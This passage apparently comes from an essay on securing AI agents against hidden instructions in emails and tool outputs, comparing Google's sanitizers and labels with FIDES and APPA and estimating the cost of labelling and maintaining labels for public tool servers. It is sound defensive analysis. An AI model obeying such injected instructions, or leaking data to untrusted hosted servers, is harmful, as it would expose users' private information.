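Google's security team gave developers sanitizers as well as labels. The sanitizers can remove the dangerous parts of HTML and leave the rest, but nobody has a function that reliably removes hidden instructions from an email. The closest equivalents are the yes-or-no answers in FIDES and the fixed formats in APPA, which discard nearly all of the text. A company could therefore copy Google's review process and still have far more work blocked than Google did.

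A security team also couldn't keep up with labelling the tools on all public servers. According to Afsar, the official registry grew by about 195 servers a day between mid-July and late August 2026. If the new servers resemble those in Afsar's random sample, about half work, with an average of 14 tools each. That makes roughly 1,350 new tools a day, which would take 225 hours a day to label at ten minutes per tool. But a company needs labels only for the tools its own agents use. At the same speed, 200 tools would take 33 hours.

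The labels would then need maintenance. Afsar cites a study by Bharti in which only 8.6% of servers changed their registry descriptions over 89 days, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. But a developer can change what a tool does without changing its description, so checking only the servers whose descriptions change isn't enough.

If a public server runs on the user's own computer, a company can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of one version. Its security team can read that code, label the tools and block updates until someone has reviewed them. This brings the server closer to Google's situation, but it also delays security fixes.

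A company can't do this with a hosted server because the operator may change the code at any time. The company can still choose labels that don't depend on the code, by treating everything the server returns as untrusted and everything an agent sends to it as disclosed to the operator. An agent could then use a hosted translation server for a public press release but not for a salary list, even if the operator is honest and deletes every text after translating it.
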